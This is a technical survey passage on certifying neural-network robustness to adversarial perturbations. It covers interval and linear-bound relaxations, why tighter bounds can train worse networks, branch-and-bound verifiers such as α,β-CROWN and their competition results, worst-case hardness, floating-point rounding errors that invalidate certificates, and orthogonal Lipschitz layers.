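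For each test digit, their program searched the training set for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations. It then moved the test digit towards that image as far as the radius allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results. At a radius of 0.4, the automatic method changed people's labels in 37% of cases, and the manual edits changed them in 88%.

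Tramèr and colleagues ran these images through a network trained with CROWN-IBP, which combines intervals with backward linear bounds. The network had a certified accuracy of 87% at this radius. On the 100 automatically altered images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the manual edits, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The certificate was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed the same answer throughout a region that contained images of other digits.

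The fault lies in the specification rather than in loose bounds, because an exact verifier would have accepted the same network. Adversarial training leads to the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues took images altered within a radius of 0.3 and selected those to which people gave a new label. An ordinary network agreed with people on 33% of these images, and a network trained adversarially at that radius agreed on none. Across a series of adversarially trained networks, agreement fell as the training radius grew.

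Such a network can still score well because the test set contains few of these ambiguous images. It can also rely on features that happen to predict the label in this dataset and are hard to disturb. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which in MNIST is a fairly good and very robust sign of an 8 but has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Training on shifted and rotated digits made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained for large radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

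The usual radii for colour images are much smaller, at 2/255 and 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people about CIFAR-10 images, and that a pattern of size 16/255 can make a photograph of a cat look like a printed shower curtain. Some researchers had already tried to train networks to be robust at 32/255.

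## Experiments: why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Interval bounds are the loosest in common use, and training on them lowers clean accuracy a lot. But looseness isn't the whole problem, because training on tighter bounds often produces worse networks. Jovanović and colleagues call this the paradox of certified training.

They compared five relaxations on MNIST. To measure tightness, they took one ordinarily trained network and recorded the share of test images that each relaxation certified at 100 radii up to 0.07. The area under the curve of share against radius equals the average certified radius per image. They then trained the same architecture with each relaxation at a radius of 0.3 and certified each trained network with the relaxation used to train it.

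| Relaxation | Average certified radius on the fixed network | Certified at 0.3 after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.007 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 0.018 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 0.022 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 0.030 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 0.034 | 70.2% |

Like a zonotope, the hybrid box (hBox) tracks dependence between neurons through linear layers and stable ReLUs, but it gives each unstable ReLU a new interval. CROWN-IBP (R) uses IBP for the inner layers and CROWN's backward bounds for the output. On the fixed network, CROWN's average radius was nearly five times IBP's. After training, IBP certified about 17 more images per hundred than CROWN.

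Jovanović and colleagues repeated the comparison on six combinations of dataset and network, and IBP came first in five. The exception was a small fully connected network for pictures of clothing, where CROWN-IBP (R) led by 0.7 points.

With a perfect optimiser, training with a strictly tighter relaxation would never certify fewer training inputs than training with a looser one. On any network, hBox certifies every input that IBP certifies. So with the weights for which IBP certifies the most training inputs, hBox certifies at least as many, and its own best weights do at least as well. The 3.1-point gap between hBox and IBP therefore cannot come from what hBox is able to prove. Either training failed to find weights as good as IBP's, or the weights it found worked less well on new images. This argument does not cover CROWN or DeepZ, because each gives looser bounds than IBP on some networks.

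### Jumps in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the worse training to two properties of the training loss. The first is discontinuity. CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU from below with one of two lines, and a tiny change in the weights can switch it from one to the other. For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x in [−1, 1], where w is trainable. Its true minimum is 1 for every w up to 1. For w ≤ 0, CROWN uses the lower line 0 and returns exactly 1. Once w exceeds 0, CROWN switches to the line x + w, and the lower bound drops from 1 to w.

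Certified training tries to raise lower bounds like this one. Suppose w drifts from −0.01 to 0.01 because that helps with another image. The bound falls from 1 to 0.01, and the gradient just before the jump was zero. After the jump, the gradient pushes w up towards 1, where the bound recovers, although lowering w by 0.01 would have restored it.

For hBox, the jumps occur where a neuron becomes stable. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x + w), and the output is their difference, which is always 0. While w is between −1 and 1, hBox gives each neuron its own interval [0, 1 + w], so the lower bound on the difference is −(1 + w). At w = 1 both neurons become stable, and the bound jumps from nearly −2 to exactly 0. Training that starts at w = 0.9 lowers w, which moves it away from the jump. IBP's bound is never better than hBox's here, but it changes continuously, falling to −2 as w increases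 and then staying there.

In a real network, any ReLU can cause such a jump. To measure the effect of jumps on training, Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened IBP in two ways. One version widened both ends of every interval by a fixed 1.5 before each ReLU. The other widened them by an amount that varied between 0 and 1.5 in a sawtooth pattern, which made the bounds tighter but added jumps. Certified accuracy was 77.3% with fixed widening. With the sawtooth, it was 79.6% with few jumps, 71.9% with 300 times as many, and 11.3% with 1,000 times as many, which is no better than giving every image the same label. On any given network, the sawtooth bounds prove at least as much as the fixed ones, so the drop in accuracy must come from training.

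The same experiment shows that looseness is no advantage in itself. As the fixed widening grew from 0.01 to 5, certified accuracy fell from 85.4% to 13.4%.

### Curved losses

DeepZ has no jumps, because its bounds merge smoothly into the exact ReLU as a neuron becomes stable. But the slope of its lines, u/(u − l), depends on the weights, so the bounds are curved functions of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues call this property sensitivity.

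The two identical neurons can illustrate it. Subtract w/2 from their difference, so that the output always equals −w/2. Training should then lower w to raise the lower bound, and with IBP it does so from any starting point. For w between −1 and 1, DeepZ's bound is

−(1 − w²)/2 − w/2.

This is tighter than IBP's bound, but it has a dip at w = 0.5. Training that starts at w = 0.75 raises w to 1 and gets stuck there with a bound of −0.5, whereas the bound at w = −1 would have been +0.5.

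In larger networks the curves can be far more complicated. Jovanović and colleagues study how the output bounds change as the first layer's weights shift by an amount δ along the gradient. For IBP and hBox, the bounds consist of straight pieces. For DeepZ and CROWN, they are ratios of polynomials, and each extra layer can multiply the degree by three times the layer's width. With three linear layers of 100 neurons, the degree can reach 60,000 in the worst case, though a high degree does not prove that a trained network has many bad local optima.

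By these criteria, hBox has jumps, DeepZ is sensitive, and CROWN and CROWN-IBP (R) have both problems. Only IBP has neither, which fits the results but does not prove the explanation. A direct test would need a tight relaxation without either problem, and Jovanović and colleagues could not build one. In one attempt, they removed CROWN's switching by always using the lower line x for unstable ReLUs. This created a new jump where a neuron turns off, and removing that jump made the bounds much looser. Both versions trained worse networks than CROWN did, and none of their modified relaxations beat IBP.

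### Small and large radii

Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, had already looked at the shape of the loss during training. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 while raising the perturbation radius from zero to a target of 8/255. CROWN-IBP and CAP (whose bounds match DeepZ's) began with lower losses than IBP, but their losses varied much more along each gradient step, and their successive gradients were less consistent. By the time the radius reached its target, both did worse than IBP. Lee and colleagues suggest that training on tight bounds settles early on weights that suit small perturbations and then cannot move far enough to reach weights that suit large ones.

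They support this with a theorem that limits how much the gradient can change between two nearby sets of weights. The limit depends on the slopes of the final linear bound with respect to the input, and on how fast those slopes change with the weights. These terms are zero for IBP because its final bound has no slope. Jovanović and colleagues object that the theorem assumes a smoothness that CROWN-IBP lacks because it has jumps. The theorem also gives only an upper limit, so the measurements are better evidence that tight bounds make training rougher.

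Lee and colleagues' results also show that the paradox depends on the radius. These are certified accuracies for a small CIFAR-10 network, with each method certified by its own bounds:

| Radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP | CAP | Lee and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 44.6% | 49.9% | 51.5% | 50.6% |
| 4/255 | 37.2% | 35.5% | 38.1% | 38.5% |
| 8/255 | 29.1% | 24.6% | 27.0% | 30.3% |
| 16/255 | 21.7% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 22.1% |

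At 2/255, both tighter methods beat IBP, so the paradox does not appear. Lee and colleagues designed a method to have both tight bounds and a smooth loss. It starts from CROWN-IBP and uses a single gradient step to choose the slope of each unstable ReLU's lower line. Most slopes end up at zero, which keeps the loss smooth. Setting all of them to zero also made the loss smooth, but it loosened the bounds and worsened the results.

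### Smoothing the loss

If a badly behaved loss holds tight relaxations back, repairing the loss should make them competitive. Balauca, Müller and colleagues tested this prediction in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) by replacing the loss at the current weights with its average over nearby weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution. In the CROWN example, averaging turns the sudden drop at w = 0 into a steep slope. Unlike randomized smoothing, this method adds noise to the weights rather than the inputs, and only during training.

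Balauca and colleagues prove that the smoothed loss has no jumps and has shallower local minima than the original loss. The amount of noise has to be right. On a 3-layer network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.00005 removed a bad local minimum, but a standard deviation ten times as large made the loss almost flat.

Computing the average exactly is infeasible, so they estimated it in two ways. The first, PGPE, makes random changes to the weights, measures the loss after adding and after subtracting each change, and moves the weights in the directions that reduce the loss. It needs no gradients, so it can take into account the height of a jump in the loss. They trained a 3-layer network with about 5,000 to 7,000 parameters using either PGPE or ordinary gradients, then certified every network with the same complete verifier, MN-BaB.

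| Dataset and radius | IBP, ordinary | DeepPoly, ordinary | IBP, PGPE | DeepPoly, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2% | 66.7% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 34.1% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

IBP does better in all four comparisons with ordinary gradients, and DeepPoly, whose bounds are the same as CROWN's, does better in all four with PGPE. Part of this reversal comes from IBP losing three to four points under PGPE. With each relaxation paired with its better optimiser, DeepPoly leads by 0.3 and 1.3 points at the smaller radii and trails by about three points at the larger ones. PGPE also started from adversarially trained weights, so the optimiser was not the only difference. The strongest support for the explanation is DeepPoly's gain of 7.6 points on MNIST at radius 0.3.

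For larger networks, Balauca and colleagues used RGS, which averages ordinary gradients at two randomly perturbed copies of the weights. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with a 5-layer network of 281,000 parameters, smoothed DeepPoly training reached 54.9% certified accuracy, compared with 53.8% for MTL-IBP and 45.4% for IBP. On a network with 1.25 million parameters, it reached 59.3%, compared with 56.4% for MTL-IBP.

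However, DeepPoly had reached 53.2% on the smaller of these networks without smoothing. Smoothing therefore contributed less than two points of DeepPoly's nine-and-a-half-point lead over IBP. RGS is also a weak test of the role of jumps, because gradients on either side of a jump contain no information about its height.

The main obstacle is compute. On the 281,000-parameter network, a full run of smoothed DeepPoly training takes about 350 GPU-hours, compared with one for IBP and just over three for MTL-IBP. RGS only doubles the compute needed for DeepPoly training, so most of it goes to the bounds themselves. Some PGPE runs took more than a week on eight GPUs. Smoothed training with tighter bounds was infeasible on the standard 7-layer network, which has 17 million parameters. MTL-IBP certifies about 64% of images at 2/255 on that network. The compute required is a further reason why developers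 use loose bounds, whatever the shape of the loss.

In 2026, Melis and colleagues kept the interval loss and added an adversarially trained teacher. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also uses teachers that resist attacks but have no proof of robustness.

### Retuning the older methods

A comparison of training methods can also mislead if researchers tune some methods more carefully than others. Every method has settings that trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy, and most papers report only one choice. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched for each method's Pareto front, the set of results that no other setting improves on in both clean and certified accuracy. They tested IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP on the standard 7-layer network, with 300 training runs per method and benchmark. They used fast, incomplete verifiers during the search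 and α,β-CROWN for the final certificates, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

The older methods can perform much better than their published results. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, *CTBENCH* had reported 67.6% clean accuracy and 57.1% certified accuracy for CROWN-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues found settings that raised clean accuracy to 77.7% with the same certified accuracy. Recent papers had dropped the ordinary loss from IBP and CROWN-IBP training, but Kaulen and colleagues found that the best results depended on starting with some weight on it and gradually shifting towards the robust loss.

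For each method, the table shows the run with the highest certified accuracy and lists clean accuracy first. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.2% / 56.0% | 51.0% / 35.4% | 31.9% / 21.8% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3% / 60.9% | 49.7% / 34.8% | 30.8% / 22.2% |
| SABR | 79.9% / 64.5% | 54.9% / 35.0% | 40.6% / 28.9% |
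| MTL-IBP | 79.1% / 64.6% | 51.9% / 35.7% | 39.8% / 30.7% |

Runs with different random seeds had standard deviations of up to 0.5 points, so the smallest gaps in the table could be due to chance. On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is about three points above the previous best. At 8/255, IBP had already reached 35.0% on the same architecture in 2021, and five years of new methods have added less than one point. On MNIST at 0.3, all four methods certify between 93% and 94% of images.

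Even these figures are probably too high. Researchers in this field commonly choose settings based on test-set results, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same so that their numbers would be comparable. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 search using a fifth of the training images to choose the settings, and kept the test set for the final measurement. Every method's Pareto front was worse at 2/255, and nearly all of the results were worse at 8/255. Holding back those images may also have left less data for training, which would explain part of the drop.

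CROWN-IBP can gradually replace its tighter bounds with plain interval bounds during training, and the tuning search covered how far to take this replacement. At radius 2/255, the best settings kept the tighter bounds' share of the robust loss at 87% or more until the end of training, while at 8/255 they reduced it to 6% or less. This matches the dependence on radius that Lee and colleagues had observed, even though the search used no information about jumps or smoothness.

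### What a bound can prove and what training can find

When IBP beats a tighter relaxation, the cause could be the bounds themselves or how well training finds good weights. Published comparisons often don't separate the two, because Jovanović and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both certified each network with the bounds used to train it. A network could therefore score badly just because those bounds were a poor way to certify it.

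Balauca and colleagues' results largely rule this out for their networks, because they used one strong verifier and also measured accuracy under attack. On MNIST at 0.3, the network trained on DeepPoly with ordinary gradients had a certified accuracy of 66.69% and classified 66.70% of images correctly under attack, so a perfect verifier could have added at most 0.01 points. The IBP-trained network scored more than ten points higher on both measures, so it really was more robust.

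Another experiment tests whether training from scratch misses better weights. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, smoothed DeepPoly training of the 5-layer network from scratch reached 25.3% certified accuracy. Starting the same training from IBP-trained weights, which gave 41.1% clean and 29.1% certified accuracy, raised these figures to 41.7% and 29.3%. Better weights therefore existed, and DeepPoly training did not move away from them when it started there, but it did not reach them from scratch.

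Balauca and colleagues suspect that large radii also require the stronger constraints that interval training imposes, because more neurons become unstable and certification gets harder. That may be true of larger networks, but it does not explain the 25.3% result, since the network's accuracy under attack was only 25.9%.

The effect of the bounds is clearest at small radii, where tight relaxations are easier to train. At 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues compared IBP and CROWN-IBP using the same architecture, number of training runs and final verifier. CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy was seven percentage points higher, and its certified accuracy was five points higher. Loose bounds therefore cause much of the accuracy loss in IBP-trained networks at that radius. At 8/255, the success of interval training depends a good deal on which networks gradient descent can find, so it is poor evidence that only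 the functions IBP favours can be certified.

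## Tests of verifiers on fixed networks

When a verifier fails to certify a network, the network may be unsafe, the bounds may be too loose, or the verifier may have run out of time. Running stronger verifiers on the same weights helps separate these causes. Because the network's behaviour doesn't change, such tests also show how many more proofs a developer can get from computation alone.

### Proofs without splitting

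ACAS Xu allows a clean comparison of verifiers. It is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. The 2026 verification competition used 186 properties of these networks, and three verifiers settled all of them, finding 139 true and 47 false.

Ladner and colleagues also report results for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that does no splitting. It searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN's backward linear bounds, and finally adjusts the slopes of those bounds by gradient ascent. SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 true properties. The other 85 also hold, so it failed to prove them because its bounds were too loose. The table compares it with α,β-CROWN, which splits.

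| Benchmark | Problems | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Left open by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 54 | 139 | 0 |
| CORA (small image classifiers) | 180 | 21 | 25 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 (residual networks) | 200 | 0 | 127 | 40 |
| Networks from certified training | 60 | 0 | 27 | 22 |

The last two rows exaggerate the gap, because the CIFAR-100 problems exclude every image on which CROWN alone succeeds, and 48 of the 60 problems in the last row had already taken α,β-CROWN more than ten seconds. The gap was much smaller for counterexamples, where SuperSimple found 1,007 and α,β-CROWN found 1,182 over the whole regular track, so the extra computation goes mostly into proofs.

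Better tuning of SuperSimple's bounds would help only up to the limit on single-neuron relaxations. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) calls this limit the "convex relaxation barrier".

### How α,β-CROWN splits a problem

α,β-CROWN starts with the same optimised bounds as SuperSimple. The α in its name stands for the adjustable slopes. If the bounds fail to prove the property, the program splits on an unstable ReLU, which then needs no relaxation in either subproblem.

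When the program fixes a neuron as on or off, it also has to use the limit this places on the inputs. Otherwise, the backward calculation ends by substituting the full input range, including inputs that belong to the other subproblem. For example, the network 2·ReLU(x) − x has a true minimum of 0 on [−1, 1]. When the ReLU is on, the network computes x, and substituting [−1, 1] gives a lower bound of −1. Using x ≥ 0 in this subproblem raises the bound to 0.

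It does so with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Since −x is never positive here, adding β·(−x) to the output can only lower it, so any lower bound on the sum

x − βx = (1 − β)x

is also a lower bound on the output. With β = 1 the bound is exactly 0. The same step with +βx gives 0 when the ReLU is off, which completes the proof. In a large network, α,β-CROWN keeps one multiplier for every split and improves them all by gradient ascent, working on many subproblems at once on a graphics processor. It also adds linear constraints that tie several neurons together, and on small networks it can hand the problem to a general-purpose exact solver.

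Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) note in *Clip-and-Verify* that verifiers usually compute the bounds on hidden neurons only once, at the start, because updating them after every split takes too long. The relaxations of the remaining unstable neurons then stay loose, so the verifier needs more splits.

Zhou and colleagues address this by using each split to shrink the input box. In the example, the constraint x ≥ 0 cuts [−1, 1] down to [0, 1]. The program has already stored a linear bound on each hidden neuron in terms of the inputs, so it only needs to evaluate those bounds again on the smaller box. For one network with three hidden layers, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds to compute the bounds from scratch. A slower variant tightens each neuron's bound directly under the constraint. On some benchmarks, they reduced the number of subproblems by as much as 96%.

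α,β-CROWN included this technique when it won the 2025 competition, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It has won every year since 2021.

### What the competition results measure

The regular track in 2026 had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. α,β-CROWN settled 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 92%, and PyRAT came third with 79%. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

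These high shares depend heavily on the choice of problems. Nearly a third concern sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. The largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is used in 18 problems, some of which allow only one pixel to change. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) argue in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* that the competition has focused on problems that verifiers can solve within tens of seconds, and that developers have optimised their tools for those problems.

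Some of the networks were also trained using a verifier's bounds. The benchmark descriptions mention such training for about 17 of the 467 networks, including the CIFAR-100 residual networks, but these networks supply roughly 760 of the problems, or more than a fifth.

Even networks from certified training can take too long to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark in the last row of the table, trained six networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 5% of the 60,000 problems. The timeouts were unevenly spread:

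| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 layers, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 7 wider layers, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 7 layers, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 7 wider layers, 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

At 2/255, the wider network has the lower certified accuracy, but if both networks were robust on every image that timed out, it would lead the standard network by 74.6% to 72.6%. A developer who picks the network with the higher certified accuracy may therefore get the one that α,β-CROWN can check faster rather than the more robust one. At 8/255, there are too few timeouts for this to matter much.

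### Networks trained without a verifier

Liao and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN on six networks that were not trained to be easy to verify, and on one residual network that was. "Robust at most" is the share of images that the network classified correctly both before and after the team's attacks. The digit classifiers are fully connected, so "5 × 100" means five layers of 100 neurons.

| Network | ReLUs | Robust at most | Proved in 10 s | Proved in 2,000 s | Undecided |
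|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5 × 100 | 500 | 90% | 33% | 40% | 50% |
| MNIST 5 × 200 | 1,000 | 96% | 46% | 50% | 46% |
| MNIST 8 × 100 | 800 | 86% | 23% | 28% | 58% |
| MNIST 8 × 200 | 1,600 | 91% | 35% | 37% | 54% |
| MNIST 6 × 500 | 3,000 | 94% | 41% | 44% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 convolutional | 16,634 | 62% | 34% | 42% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 residual, trained for verification | 107,496 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0% |

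On the first six networks, giving the verifier 200 times as long raised the share of images proved by only two to eight percentage points. Each further level of splitting can double the number of subproblems, so 200 times the computation is enough for fewer than eight more levels of a full tree. Other exact methods did little better. On the smallest network, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per image, the best of three such methods proved 49% of images.

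The residual network has over 200 times as many ReLUs as the smallest digit classifier, and α,β-CROWN settled every image in about two seconds on average. But the network's clean accuracy is only 29%. Verifiability does not generally require accuracy this low, since newer certified training at the same radius of 8/255 gives clean accuracies above 50%.

The undecided images do not show that the first six networks are fragile. Liao and colleagues built a hybrid verifier that runs α,β-CROWN briefly, then works through the network neuron by neuron, computing bounds with an exact solver. In each calculation it treats only a few important ReLUs exactly and relaxes the rest. This reduced the undecided share from 20–58% to 8–15% and took an average of 46 to 417 seconds per image. The hybrid verifier therefore decided most of the previously undecided images with computing time of the same order and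 no retraining.

Shmuel and Katz apply the same selectivity to joint bounds. Joint bounds for all neurons take too long to compute, so their method uses them for a small set and keeps single-neuron bounds for the others. It chooses the set using the rules verifiers use to decide which neuron to split, because those rules already identify neurons with damagingly loose relaxations. On fully connected digit classifiers, the method solved 49% more problems than the standard version of the verifier Marabou, in 17% less time. Marabou is a modest baseline. On Liao and colleagues' smallest network, it verified 28% of images with a 10,000-second limit, while α,β-CROWN verified 40% with a 2,000-second limit.

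The largest recent gains are for perturbations measured in the ℓ2 norm. The possible inputs then form a ball, but most linear-bound methods enclose each layer's values in a box. A box around a ball in n dimensions reaches √n times as far from the centre, a factor of 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. An earlier method replaced the boxes with ellipsoids aligned to the coordinate axes, which works well only if the network's training also limited its Lipschitz constant. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a method that tracks how each weight matrix tilts and stretches the set. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks without Lipschitz limits, it improved verified accuracy by 17–57.5% over the best earlier methods, and by 27–63.5% with splitting. Until then, developers who wanted tight ℓ2 certificates from these verifiers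 had a strong reason to train Lipschitz-limited networks, largely because of the verifiers' own looseness.

### What exact verification favours

A verifier that always reaches an answer still favours some networks, because it reaches the answer sooner on them. The exact solvers mentioned above show why. They describe each unstable ReLU with input x between l and u by an output y and a variable a that must be 0 or 1, subject to

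y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

These constraints force y = x when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. Liao and colleagues prove that if a may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints become the triangle relaxation. The exact problem therefore differs from the relaxed one only in requiring a to be 0 or 1 for each unstable ReLU, and each extra binary variable can double the number of cases.

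A stable neuron needs no binary variable, so exact verification tends to be easier for functions with few bends near the data. Having few bends is closer to the ordinary idea of simplicity than the sign condition that makes interval bounds exact. But the number of unstable neurons depends on the network as well as the function. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes x, which has no bends, with two unstable neurons. Loose bounds also slow verification, because a verifier can treat a neuron as stable only after proving that the sign of its input is fixed.

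Developers can train for stability directly by penalizing neurons whose lower and upper bounds have opposite signs. Interval training has a similar effect as a by-product. The earlier comparison of MTL-IBP with IBP showed that more stability is not always better, because a verifier that splits can handle a moderate number of unstable neurons.

The signs of the weights also affect how much computation verification needs. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) show in *SART* that a verifier can leave out half of the binary variables for the last layer of ReLUs. When the verifier minimises the output, the minimisation already pushes each positively weighted ReLU down to its true value, the larger of 0 and its input, so only the negatively weighted neurons need binary variables. When it maximises the output, only the positively weighted neurons need them.

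With 20 unstable neurons in that layer, ten of each sign, each bound involves at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases. If all 20 have the same sign, one bound needs no splitting but the other may involve about a million cases. An even split therefore keeps the larger of the two maximums as low as possible. The sign pattern that suits IBP is different, because it depends on the signs of whole paths through the network. Xu and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, the binary variables for earlier layers are all necessary. Their verifier works around this limit by treating each hidden layer in turn as the last one, which gives tight bounds that make later neurons stable. It timed out up to 40% less often than β-CROWN, an earlier part of α,β-CROWN.

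### Worst-case difficulty

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, even for networks built from very simple parts. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows this with a network that takes an input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each vertex i of a graph and adds up |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges, using two ReLUs per edge. The sum has a maximum at which every input is 0 or 1, and there it equals the number of edges that join a 0 to a 1. Finding the largest such number is MAX-CUT, a well-known NP-hard problem. A verifier that could always quickly decide whether the output stays at or below a given number could therefore be used to solve MAX-CUT quickly.

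The triangle relaxation already gives a loose bound for a graph of three vertices that are all connected to each other. At most two of the three edges can join a 0 to a 1, so the true maximum is 2. The relaxation bounds the absolute value for each edge separately by 1, so its bound is 3. The network computes a convex function with one hidden layer and six ReLUs.

Such constructions might depend on exact coincidences between weights that training would never produce. Soltanalian tested this by adding independent Gaussian noise to every weight and bias, with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, and proved that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on average over this noise for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer whose neurons each take at most three inputs.

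The proof encodes a logical formula with m clauses as a network whose maximum output is one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true at once. It uses formulas that either can be fully satisfied or always leave at least a tenth of the clauses false. The maximum is at least m/60 above the threshold in the first case and at least m/60 below it in the second. The combined effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but it is almost always smaller than this margin, so the noisy network has the same answer as the original with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8).

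Neither NP-hardness nor Soltanalian's theorem depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the stronger assumption that solving such formulas takes exponential time. The theorem concerns the worst starting network and does not imply that trained networks are usually hard. Better evidence about trained networks comes from measurements such as those by Liao and colleagues, who found hard cases with only 500 ReLUs.

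### Rounding

The competition had to change its rules because proofs are about real numbers, while networks round. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated a specification's constraints by a small tolerance, so one verifier could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample that relies on the tolerance still earns its points but no longer counts against a verifier that proved the property. The input itself must satisfy the specification exactly.

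*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests whether conservative bounds absorb rounding errors. It uses a certifier by Tobler and colleagues with a formal proof of correctness. The certifier computes Lipschitz certificates in exact fractions, so its own arithmetic involves no rounding, but the proof assumes that the network also computes without rounding.

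Murray found false certificates for all three of the certifier's original image models. In each case, the deployed network classified a pair of inputs within the certified radius differently. These radii were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search over ordinary images found no false certificates at the radii used in practice, 0.141 to 0.3 in the ℓ2 norm. The rounding errors in these models are very small and most images pass the check by a comfortable margin, but the certifier checks neither the size of the errors nor the margin.

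The result changes if someone tampers with the weights. Murray altered the three models so that rounding errors grew about a millionfold while the Lipschitz constants stayed the same. The digit classifier's test accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and it still received certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 images. Murray's search refuted 24 of those certificates at the standard radius. For the altered CIFAR-10 model, it refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. These are minimum counts, since the search can miss counterexamples. Such a certificate is therefore weak evidence that a model from an untrusted supplier is robust.

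A smaller Lipschitz constant cannot solve the problem, because a network that rounds has no Lipschitz constant at all: two inputs can be arbitrarily close and still produce outputs that differ by a fixed rounding step. Murray keeps the constant of the real-number network and adds a separate allowance, requiring

margin > L·ε + rounding allowance,

where L bounds how fast the margin can change. The allowance must cover every input within ε, not just the one under test. Murray proved the theory correct with the proof assistant Rocq, although the program that applies it is an unverified Python implementation. It rejected all the certificates that the counterexamples had refuted. The share of inputs both correct and certified fell only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the model's rounding errors before deployment recovered most of the loss.

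An allowance for rounding error is itself an over-approximation and can be far too loose. ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding, includes a GPU version of DeepPoly. When Murray ran this version in the 32-bit arithmetic that the deployed models use, it certified almost nothing on four of five image models.

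## Benchmark record: which architectures reach high certified accuracy

Designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks choose every component with the certificate in mind, so their choices over the years are evidence about selection pressure, the advantage that a demand for certificates gives some architectures over others. The evidence is observational, so a component may also have spread for reasons unrelated to certification.

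A change of component suggests selection pressure if designers of certified models made it, experiments that vary only that component show a gain in certified accuracy, and the same change brings no gain, or does harm, in networks that need no certificate. The last condition excludes general improvements that every developer would adopt.

Most results for these models use the ℓ2 norm and a radius of 36/255, or 0.141. A perturbation of that length can change a single colour value of one pixel by 36 levels out of 255, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about two thirds of a level each.

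### Orthogonal weights

In an ordinary layer, the weights can take any values. Designers of certified models replaced them with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. Such a layer has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, and gradients keep their length as they pass back through it. Plain gradient descent would soon break the orthogonality, so the layer computes its weights from unconstrained parameters, using a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, used

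W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹,

where A is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses its sign. SOC, another method from 2021, uses the matrix exponential I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, cut off after a few terms, so its layers are only approximately orthogonal. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, introduced the BRO layer,

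W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This matrix reverses the part of the input that lies along V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged. It needs no approximation, and V can be narrow, which saves memory.

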